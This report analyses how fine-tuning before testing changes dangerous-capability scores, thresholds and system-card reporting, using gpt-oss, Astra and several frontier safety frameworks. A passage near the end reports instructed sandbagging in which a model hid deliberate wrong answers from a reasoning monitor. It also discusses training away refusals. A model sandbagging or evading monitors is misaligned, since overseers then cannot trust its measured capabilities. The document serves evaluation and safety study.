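Training every model equally also takes longer. For one small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel needed 19 minutes for an ordinary test, about two hours with their method, and more than ten hours with conventional fine-tuning. Testers have to repeat the training for every model, and they can't train a closed model unless its developer offers fine-tuning.

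Even when equal training works, it measures only a model's potential, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from its performance as released. Potential matters to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, so in the invented example they should choose Z. Someone who will use the model as released should choose Y.

### Estimating the missing scores from anchor models

Testers who can't adapt every model can adapt a few and estimate what the others would gain. They run these few, called anchor models, both frozen and adapted. Exam boards do something similar, called test equating, when students sit different versions of an exam. They use the marks of students who took both versions to work out how a mark on one translates into a mark on the other.

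The simplest estimate adds the anchors' average gain to the rival's frozen score. With $n$ anchors, the estimated adapted score is

$$\hat{A}_r = F_r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - F_i).$$

If X is the only anchor in the invented example, the estimate for Z is 58 + 22 = 80, which is correct. The estimate for Y is 64 + 22 = 86, which is 16 points too high and would put Y first instead of last. The method works only for models that gain about as much as the anchor.

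Adding a fixed number of points to a frozen model's score also fails near the top of the scale. On the diagnosis test, Wang and Heckel's training raised Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3% and MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%, an average gain of 18.5 points. Adding that gain to a frozen score of 90% would give 108.5%.

Comparing odds (the share of answers that are right divided by the share that are wrong) avoids this problem, because multiplying odds never produces an impossible score. The odds rose by a factor of 2.6 for the first model and 2.7 for the second. A frozen score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying them by 2.7 gives about 24 to 1, or 96%. However, two related models are too few to show that the factor is constant.

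Choosing the wrong anchors can cause large errors. In the data of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, equal training erased newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K over older models with the same pretraining compute, so the older models must have gained about 19 points more. Using them as anchors would therefore make the estimates for the newer models about 19 points too high. Using Wang and Heckel's base model as the anchor would make the estimates for its fine-tuned versions about 27 points too high on average.

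Anchors should also be about the same size as the models they stand for. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which covers puzzle-trained models of ten sizes, fine-tuning on answers alone improved single-attempt accuracy at every size. But it improved pass@16 less in larger models, so using a small anchor to estimate a large model's pass@16 gain would give too high a figure. Among models of the same size, though, those with stronger pretraining stayed ahead after fine-tuning. Anchors are therefore probably most reliable within one family and size.

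With several anchors, testers can see how uncertain the estimate is. If the anchors' gains have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error for a new model's gain is about

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

Suppose X, Y and Z are all anchors for a fourth model. Their gains of 22, 6 and 22 points average about 17, with a standard deviation of 9, so the estimated gain for the fourth model is 17 points with a standard error of about 11. A 5-point lead over that model would be very weak evidence of a real difference. The formula assumes that the fourth model resembles the anchors, so the true uncertainty is larger if that model comes from a different family.

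In OpenAI's case, even one anchor would have helped. Fine-tuning DeepSeek R1 for biology in the same way as gpt-oss would have shown directly whether gpt-oss was still ahead, and given a rough idea of how much Kimi K2 and Qwen3 might gain. Wallace and colleagues did include Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what browsing adds to an open model, but that comparison can't show the effect of training in biology.

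### Converting gains into pretraining compute

Ten points on one benchmark may be much harder to gain than ten points on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) therefore proposed expressing gains as pretraining compute. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score after adaptation, and a frozen model of the same family would need compute $C'$ to match it. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. A gain of 5 means that adaptation raised the score as much as using five times the pretraining compute would have.

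Researchers rarely have a frozen model with exactly the same score as the adapted one, so they often estimate the gain from a trend. If frozen scores rise by $b$ points for each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of $g$ points is worth

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{g/b}.$$

Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* gives a slope of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute for GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, based on older models. If the invented test had the same slope, X's 22-point gain would be equivalent to using 68 times its pretraining compute, and Y's 6-point gain to using about 3 times. These figures are very sensitive to the slope. If it were 8 points instead of 12, X's gain would be equivalent to using about 560 times its compute.

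Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to published results for fine-tuning, prompting, tools and other ways of improving a trained model. Most of these methods helped as much as multiplying the training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they concern models like GPT-3 and PaLM.

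Later estimates are of a similar size. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that the gain from early reasoning models on three science and mathematics benchmarks was equivalent to using around 10 times the pretraining compute. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) tested an 8-billion-weight Llama on MMLU. Letting the model look up relevant texts was equivalent to training it with 3.56 times the compute, and combining all the methods was equivalent to at least 11 times. The multipliers differed between groups of MMLU subjects, so even one benchmark doesn't have a single multiplier.

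The benefit of fine-tuning can vary greatly between benchmarks. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved performance on MATH, a set of competition problems, by as much as multiplying the training compute by 1,700 would have, but the equivalent multiplier on GSM8K was only 5. They consider some of their highest estimates implausible. A safer figure for MATH is a lower bound of 67, because Minerva with 8 billion weights beat PaLM with 540 billion.

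A very high value can mean that adaptation helps a lot, or that more pretraining barely helps on that test. If no amount of pretraining would let a frozen model do the task, the measure has no meaningful value. Davidson and colleagues give the example of running code or browsing the web, which a language model without tools can't do.

The gain can also change with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in which replacing an older network design with a modern transformer had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 6.3 in small runs, and by 26 in runs with 30 times as much compute. Those experiments tested a design change rather than adaptation, but they show why a multiplier measured on a small model may be wrong for a large one. The same article notes that developers often don't disclose their training compute, and nobody can calculate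 the ratio properly without it.

Compute-equivalent gain is useful for comparing the size of improvements, but it doesn't correct a comparison in which only one model was adapted. Suppose models X and Z belong to the same family, and Z had twice as much pretraining compute. If adapting X is equivalent to multiplying its pretraining compute by 5, the adapted X beats the frozen Z. If Z gains the same factor, which can't be determined from X's gain alone, the adapted Z performs like a frozen model with 10 times X's compute and beats the adapted X.

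*Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a preliminary analysis linked to the nonprofit SaferAI, lists the measure's problems among its limitations. It recommends studying performance directly on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities instead of relying on compute equivalents. For gpt-oss, that would have meant fine-tuning the rival models and rerunning the biology tests, which Wallace and colleagues say they didn't have the capacity to do for every model.

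## Capability thresholds set with frozen models

Part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most internal tests, and that o3 was below the company's "High" capability threshold. OpenAI had defined that threshold by what a model could help people do, not by a score. Developers also use "threshold" for scores on particular tests and for comparisons with earlier models. Training a model before the test affects each of these differently.

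### Effects, scores and comparisons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the High threshold for biology at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from possible paths to severe harm and defines each "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum capability a model needs to cause that harm.

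Adaptation doesn't change the meaning of a threshold like this, but it can change which versions of a model people have. If $\mathcal{A}_u$ is the set of versions available to user $u$, the help that counts is

$$H(u) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_u} P(\text{success} \mid u, a) - P(\text{success} \mid u, \text{2021 tools}).$$

Suppose a novice would succeed 1% of the time with 2021 tools, 2% with the frozen model and 8% with a fine-tuned copy. The model adds 1 percentage point if nobody outside the company can fine-tune it, and 7 if the fine-tuned copy can be downloaded. Wallace and colleagues note that putting together some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, but one skilled person could train the model and publish the weights for everyone else.

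OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated indicator benchmarks. These are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An indicative threshold is useful only if models that score above it are much more likely to have the real ability than models that score below it. Training on material similar to the benchmark can weaken that link, as illustrated below with invented numbers in which one in five tested models really can help a novice.

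| Model tested | Passes if it has the ability | Passes if it doesn't | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance of the ability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Trained on similar material | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |

After training, a pass is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, and a fail is stronger evidence that it doesn't. Wallace and colleagues interpret their hacking tests similarly, even without this complication. A high score doesn't guarantee that a model has reached High, but a low score strongly suggests that it lacks key skills.

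Testers could recalibrate the cutoff score by training several models whose real ability they already know and choosing a score that separates those with the capability from those without it. Hardly any such models exist for biological weapons. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold and treated ChatGPT Agent, a later system, as High. But those judgements were based partly on test scores, so using the two models to calibrate the tests would be partly circular.

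Developers compare a new version with earlier models mostly to decide whether it needs a full assessment. Google DeepMind checks new versions for "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance". OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a fine-tuned version of a model that was below the High threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. These comparisons need to treat both models the same way. Suppose an earlier model and a new one get the following scores.

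| | Frozen | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 40 | 52 |
| New model | 48 | 63 |

The new model scores 8 points higher than the earlier model when both are frozen and 11 points higher when both are adapted. Comparing the new model's adapted score with the earlier model's frozen score gives a lead of 23 points, which could trigger an unnecessary assessment. Comparing its frozen score with the earlier model's adapted score puts it 4 points behind, so a developer could miss the improvement.

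The developer's choice of earlier model for comparison also matters. If ten successive updates each add 2 points, none looks important compared with the one before, but together they add 20. Google DeepMind avoids this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment. Wallace and colleagues warn of the same problem across companies, because a series of open-weight releases could gradually push the frontier to the High threshold without any single large step.

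One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to run at twice the baseline rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If effective scale normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate means two years of growth in one, or 81-fold. Switching from frozen to adapted scores could look like such a speedup. If frozen scores on a test rise by 10 points a year and adapted scores are 10 points higher, the switch produces a 20-point gain, and progress seems to double for one year. Anthropic's definition refers to aggregate capabilities rather than one benchmark, which makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

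### Fine-tuning, elicitation and margins in the frameworks

Elicitation means trying to bring out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts, tools or training. The three companies' frameworks differ in how much they specify about elicitation.

| Company | Fine-tuning before the test | Elicitation | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Recommended "if the weights will be released" | Should approximate what the expected adversary could extract | Counts each result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" |
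| Google DeepMind | Not mentioned by name | "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" | A "safety buffer" of unstated size |
| Anthropic | No specific rule | No fixed method | No fixed size |

OpenAI's wording is the clearest on fine-tuning because it bases the test on the access people will have. For a closed model, OpenAI calls for the highest-capability settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). It also lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights as changes that can require a new assessment.

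That wording comes from version 2, of April 2025. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of version 2 that day, but Constantin (2026) had reported a rewrite two weeks earlier in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so newer wording may have replaced that of version 2. The Astra announcement describes an effect in the world, finding and exploiting unknown security flaws, and adds the condition "with the right tools and access", so a threshold of this kind already allows for what users can add to a model.

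Google DeepMind's "other augmentations" could include fine-tuning, since the stated aim is to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. But the company decides for itself what is appropriate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomes several of the changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

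Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and a threshold. The October 2024 version replaced both numbers with more general requirements, including one to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic asks for strong arguments that a model is safe and explains that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it also addresses adaptation by attackers, recommending that developers protect against misuse of "stolen or modified model weights".

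Companies also have to relate these documents to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. METR (2025) offers developers a sample framework, drawn mainly from the Code's safety and security chapter, but warns that it may not fully follow the Code.

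### Expert baselines as warning lines

In biology, OpenAI compares models with human experts. Wallace and colleagues give the following baselines for the tests they ran on gpt-oss.

| Test | Expert baseline | What the baseline represents |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 54% | The 80th-percentile expert |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80% | The experts' most common answer to each question |
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | An approximate expert score |
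| TroubleshootingBench | Not given as a number | The 80th percentile of 12 experts |

A model that scores above 54% on ProtocolQA is better than about four in five experts at finding mistakes in written laboratory protocols. The 80% threshold on Tacit Knowledge, however, is the score of a group of experts, which can be higher than its members' individual scores. If nine experts each independently had a 60% chance of choosing correctly between two options, their majority answer would be right 73% of the time. So a model could beat most individual experts on Tacit Knowledge and still score below the threshold.

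Neither pass would show that a model can guide a novice through the work, though either would be a reason to look more closely. Most of these tests are harmless stand-ins for individual steps, and a novice would have to carry out many steps with real materials.

Training on material similar to the test makes a pass even harder to interpret. In early experiments, models were furthest below the experts at debugging protocols, so Wallace and colleagues had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. If the fine-tuned model had then scored 56% on ProtocolQA, above the experts' 54%, it might have become good at debugging protocols, or it might have learned what kinds of errors people and models tend to insert. It would also have had far more practice than the experts. A pass on Tacit Knowledge would be open to the same doubt, because the training data included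 a related dataset.

Even after this training, gpt-oss stayed below the 54% line. This result is more informative than a narrow pass would have been, because the training targeted this weakness. It isn't conclusive, since a better-prepared attacker might still succeed.

TroubleshootingBench could help interpret a ProtocolQA score above the threshold. Experts wrote its questions from protocols they had used themselves and that aren't available online, and the errors concern physical details such as how to break up a tissue sample. If training raised a model's ProtocolQA score above the threshold but didn't improve its TroubleshootingBench score, the training probably taught a narrow skill. However, TroubleshootingBench's own threshold is rather uncertain, because it is the 80th percentile of only 12 people's scores and depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best. Model scores are also uncertain.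 With 52 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

The fine-tuned model passed the expert line on Gryphon Free Response, which the released model had refused to answer. The improvement at least partly reflects abilities the model already had. The result still counts for an open model, because anyone with the weights can train away the refusals.

A model can also reach a threshold without further training if it has enough attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They think that many tries would be feasible for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. But voting among many answers didn't improve the model's Tacit Knowledge score.

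### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

The nonprofit METR reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning method before the release of gpt-oss and published its account in October 2025. OpenAI accepted recommendations on better elicitation or additional tests only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and the team could carry them out within 14 business days. METR saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

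METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, three requests for information and one on mitigation. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the entries in METR's summary add up to eight. METR had marked six as highly urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are robust | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance, then reran every model |
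| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with planted errors |
| Show how scores change with more computation at test time | Published this for one evaluation |
| State the attacker's assumed compute, skill and data | Described them in the published study |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for High and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained the use of ProtocolQA but published no criteria |

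METR classed the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed.

The focus on ProtocolQA came from o3's results. OpenAI considered o3 close to High, and it had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the only exception, so METR inferred that a pass there could be especially important in deciding whether a model was High. If so, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on material resembling the test that mattered most. That was the right way to look for a worst case, but had the model passed, OpenAI would have needed other evidence to interpret the result. (METR notes that o3 is also below the expert line on the newer TroubleshootingBench.)

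METR also asked which baselines a model would have to exceed to count as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that covers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. METR acknowledges that this is consistent with the Preparedness Framework. When METR asked again after the study came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how they were registered.

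Judging all the evidence together has advantages over a rigid rule, which might have classed o3 as High for passing three of four tests even though it was still poor at something a novice would need help with. But while the criteria are private, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set its thresholds for frozen or fine-tuned models, or whether it moves them when a model has trained on similar questions. METR would prefer published thresholds that stay the same between releases. As a compromise, it suggests regular updates that the company shares with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

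Two limits affect how far readers can rely on METR's review. First, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison, concerning the High criteria, between the published study and an earlier draft. Second, OpenAI didn't ask about attackers with more resources than it had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then releases the weights, which could give novices a more capable model than any OpenAI tested.

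### Should the adapted score decide?

One argument for using the adapted score to decide whether a model crosses a threshold is that attackers will adapt the model anyway. Nobody can recall open weights after a release, and fine-tuning methods keep improving. OpenAI describes test results as a lower bound, which supports this view because it implies that even a score obtained through careful adaptation may be too low.

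The opposing argument is that an adapted score measures the testers as well as the model. A team with ten times the budget could get a higher score from the same weights, so two equally capable models could fall on opposite sides of a capability threshold. The company with the weaker testers would look safer, and a company that wanted to avoid costly safeguards would have a reason to adapt its model badly.

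Frozen scores have the same problem to a lesser degree. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its evaluations before October 2024 did not use basic techniques such as best-of-N sampling or prompting the model to reason step by step.

The objection is strongest when the aim is to compare developers or track progress over time. It is weaker for a threshold defined by effect, because such a threshold concerns particular users with particular resources. Testers then need to match the skill and budget of the people they are worried about and state their assumptions, but they don't need to separate the model's ability from the skill of the person training it.

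Google DeepMind says its evaluations should generally be conservative, because others may put far more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than the company puts into its assessment. But it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may also use evidence from its own work for its thresholds on automated research. For those thresholds, the tester is the relevant user, so the measurement should include the tester's skill.

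The argument about later updates also depends on who makes them. A company that keeps its weights private can test again before it updates the model or lets customers fine-tune it, but once it publishes the weights, others can change the model without the company testing it again. So a company should probably use the adapted score to decide whether to publish the weights. For a closed model, the score mainly shows how well the company needs to protect the weights.

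### Reading the two scores together

With both scores and a line on an indicator benchmark, there are four possible results.

| Frozen score | Adapted score | Likely explanation | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below | Below | The model lacks the ability, or the training was weaker than an attacker's would be | Keep the current safeguards and test again after major changes |
| Below | Above | Adaptation makes the ability usable, or it taught mainly the test's format | If relevant users can get an adapted version, add safeguards unless further tests rule the ability out. If they can't, secure the weights and retest before offering fine-tuning |
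| Above | Below | Training damaged the model, or something went wrong in the adapted test | Go by the frozen score, because users can keep the original weights |
| Above | Above | The model may well have the ability however people use it | Add safeguards, and run deeper tests if there is reason to doubt the result |

The second row is the hardest to act on. A developer can narrow down the possible explanations with a test from a different source, or with a trial in which novices use the adapted model for a harmless laboratory task. OpenAI calls such follow-up work "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and expert testing. Until the results are in, relying on the higher score is the more cautious choice if the weights are public.

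The table works less well for scores close to the line. With a standard error of 7 points, a model that scores 3 points below the line could easily score above it on another set of questions. A model can also fall in different rows on different benchmarks. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was in the first row on ProtocolQA and the second on Gryphon Free Response. A developer therefore needs to decide beforehand how many lines, or which ones, a model has to cross.

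### Safety margins and double counting

A developer sets its warning threshold below the dangerous capability level so that it can act before a model becomes dangerous. The gap between the two levels has to allow for progress before the next assessment. If the developer tests only the frozen model, the gap also has to allow for the capability attackers could add by fine-tuning.

Let $T$ be the score at which the developer believes a model has the dangerous ability, $g$ the expected gain from adaptation, and $m$ the allowance for progress. The warning lines should be

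$$L_{\text{frozen}} = T - g - m, \qquad L_{\text{adapted}} = T - m.$$

With $T = 60$, $g = 10$ and $m = 5$, the line is 45 for a frozen score and 55 for an adapted one. A model that scores 40 frozen and 50 adapted is 5 points below the correct line either way. If the developer compares the adapted score with the frozen line of 45, the model seems to be 5 points over, because the developer has counted fine-tuning twice, once in the score and once in the line.

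If the model had scored 58 after training, the developer would have been right to raise the alarm, even though the frozen score of 40 was too low to prompt one. Measuring the gain is better than guessing it, if the training was thorough. Some attackers may do better than the testers, so it makes sense to keep part of the old allowance. Keeping 3 points would put the adapted line at 52.

These formulas are valid only if a given score reflects the same ability before and after training. If training on similar questions raises scores without adding much real ability, $T$ is too low for adapted models, and the developer has to recalibrate it before subtracting any margin.

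Double counting is harder to notice when the margin is a multiple of compute. Anthropic's old buffer was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. Davidson and colleagues found that ways to improve a trained model fairly typically help as much as a fivefold increase. If fine-tuning helps that much, a frozen model exactly six times below the threshold would have room for only another 1.2-fold increase after someone fine-tuned it. An adapted model six times below the threshold would still have room for the full sixfold increase.

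In practice, nobody could estimate the buffer that precisely. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its evaluations in one domain weren't explicitly designed to establish the sixfold gap, and that it couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. Even without exact numbers, a developer can avoid double counting by listing what each margin covers and removing anything it has since measured. OpenAI does this for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Its framework calls for either an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or a conservative upper bound on the model's real performance, but not both.

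The extra caution from double counting can later lead to too little caution. When a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the dangerous level, Google DeepMind allows itself to update the alert threshold. Suppose the developer in the example above did this and raised its only alert threshold from 45 to 55 after the false alarm. If it then tested its next model only in frozen form, a score of 52 would pass, even though fine-tuning would be expected to add 10 points and bring the model to 62, above the dangerous level of 60.

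## Reporting both scores in system cards

To avoid counting fine-tuning twice, readers need to know whether a published score comes from a frozen or an adapted model, and which warning line applies to it. The system card is the obvious place to report this. OpenAI's cards are useful for checking current practice because they cover an open model the company fine-tuned for its safety tests, closed models it tested mostly with prompts and tools, and products it trained further for one field.

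### The gpt-oss model card

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports findings for both the default gpt-oss-120b and an adversarially fine-tuned version. The default model didn't reach the indicative thresholds for High in any of the three categories that OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The fine-tuned version didn't reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI fine-tuned for only those two categories because it saw no plausible chance that training would lift the model to High in self-improvement.

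This is close to what readers need, and most of the charts also put the versions side by side.

The card's numbers are harder to combine with those of Wallace and colleagues, who describe the fine-tuning in detail. They tested a near-final checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved shortly before release), while the card covers the release version. They warn in a footnote that the numbers are "not exactly comparable". The difference between a frozen score in the card and an adapted score in the paper would include the effect of any changes between the two checkpoints. That effect is probably small, but some of the gaps that matter are also small. On the professional hacking challenges, for example, the fine-tuned model scores only 3 points below o3 in the card.

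The comparison with other open models is also ambiguous about which version of gpt-oss is meant. In the card's introduction, OpenAI compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with the default versions of rival models and finds that at least one rival comes close on most tests. A later passage makes a similar claim about "gpt-oss-120b" without giving the version. Wallace and colleagues make the claim about the released model without a web browser. Only the comparison with the fine-tuned model bears directly on what an attacker would gain from the release. On the long-answer biology test, the versions of gpt-oss had a browser, but the three rivals did not.

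Human baselines also need labels. The gpt-oss card describes 54% on ProtocolQA as the "consensus" expert baseline, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of the 80th-percentile expert. On Tacit Knowledge, the gpt-oss card gives both baselines, 63% for the 80th-percentile expert and 80% for the consensus. Every model scored between the two, so whether the models beat the experts depends on which baseline is used.

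Baselines also differ between cards. The gpt-oss card describes a virology test with 350 questions and an average human score of 40%. The Astra card describes one with 322 questions, on which 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. Its indicative threshold is 31%. A model that scored 35% would be below the human average in the first card, but above both the threshold and the 80th-percentile expert in the second.

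System cards should also report the settings used for frozen scores. gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% on AIME 2025 at low reasoning effort and 92.5% at high effort, with the same weights and no tools. A table that compared an adapted score with the low-effort score would make almost any training look effective.

### Refusals and rises from zero

The zero that the released gpt-oss scored on Gryphon Free Response came from refusals. If a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its score is

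$$s = (1 - r)\,a.$$

When a model refuses every question ($r = 1$), it scores zero however much it knows. To find out what fine-tuning taught it, testers also need a version trained only to stop refusing, which OpenAI calls a "helpful-only" version. Wallace and colleagues report that such training brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% and could do so without lowering scores on benchmarks such as GPQA.

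Suppose a released model scores 0%, its helpful-only version scores 30%, and a version with further biology training scores 36%. The model could already have earned 30 points without the biology training, which added at most 6. A system card that reported only the 0% and the 36% would make the biology training look far more effective than it was.

The Astra card uses a less resource-intensive method on its four tests for the High threshold in biology. OpenAI reports each score twice, once as measured and once with every refusal counted as a success, and treats the second as a conservative upper bound.

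| Test | Indicative threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The card doesn't include the "left out" column, but it can be calculated from the two published scores if every refusal earned zero in the lower one. The nonprofit SecureBio also leaves out refusals in its own tests. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that such a score describes the questions a model answered, not the help that users can get with the safeguards on.

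Tacit Knowledge is the only test where the way refusals are scored determines whether Astra is above or below the threshold. The test has 60 questions, so the gap between 63.3% and 90.0% is equivalent to 16 refusals. If the model had guessed at random on those 16, it would have got about four right and scored 70%, still below the threshold.

If refusals count as successes, a model that refused everything would score 100%, so more cautious training can raise a model's adjusted score without changing its knowledge. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

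The adjusted score also isn't an upper limit on what fine-tuning could achieve. Astra got more than half of the ProtocolQA questions wrong, and training might correct some of those answers. Its adjusted score of 45.4% is below the 54% threshold, but a fine-tuned Astra could conceivably exceed it.

For three newer tests related to the Critical threshold, OpenAI ran a helpful-only version and published both results.

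| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, helpful-only | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Cell entry by coronaviruses (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

Removing the refusals made little difference here, and the ordinary version did better on the first test, so refusals probably weren't what kept Astra below these thresholds. The summary table for each test gives the better of the two results. This is sensibly cautious when checking a threshold, but it can distort a comparison between models. On the coronavirus test, the ordinary Astra scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol and the helpful-only Astra slightly above it, so the ranking depends on which version is used.

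### What the closed-model cards leave open

The Astra card lists scaffolding and prompting among its elicitation methods. OpenAI calls the results a lower bound and says further prompting or fine-tuning could bring out more capability. Readers therefore get a frozen-model score and a warning that an adapted model might score higher, but no estimate of how much higher.

This is easier to defend for a closed model than for an open one. But fine-tuning would also be a check on sandbagging, and the Astra card contains evidence that this check is needed. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it missed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions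 that GPT-5.6 Sol missed on purpose. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they measure what it can do rather than what it tends to do. Still, monitoring alone can't rule out that a frozen score is too low. Training on a few good answers often recovered hidden abilities in the password-locked models, so even a small fine-tuning run on the most important tests would make a low score more believable.

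OpenAI publishes separate assessments for some models that it has trained further and offers as products. One is GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-sciences model trained from GPT-5.5. In its system card, OpenAI reports that the model exceeds GPT-5.5 in useful biology and reaches High but not Critical in the biological and chemical category. The card omits results outside biology, where OpenAI considers the two models comparable.

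OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology tests for the next version, at least six of which also appear in the Astra card, so readers can compare a specialised model with a general one. The gap between their scores would measure the effect of the extra training only if both models started from the same weights and ran under the same settings. It would also underestimate what an attacker could achieve, because the training is meant to make the model useful to researchers rather than dangerous.

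A version can also differ from its base model mainly in how often it refuses. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it rated the base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High but below Critical in cybersecurity, and that it evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber separately before launch. A separate evaluation makes sense because the base model's rating might not hold for a version that refuses less often.

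### Which version did the testers use?

One product name can cover several sets of weights. In August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT but kept the earlier ones in Codex, its coding product. The card labels them the "July" and "August" releases. According to the Astra card, its scores for older models may come from later versions and differ from the scores published at launch. A reader who takes one model's score from an old card and another's from a new card may therefore be comparing versions that nobody tested under the same conditions.

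The model version can also change during testing. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. It tested whether the model would help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. With the separate safety classifiers switched off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100%. Publishing either figure without naming the version would have misled readers about the other version.

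SecureBio tested the same checkpoint with different safeguards, including a "railfree" variant with no biological safeguards. On its virology test, the four variants in the published chart all scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions they answered. The safeguards had a much larger effect on which questions the model answered than on its accuracy on those questions.

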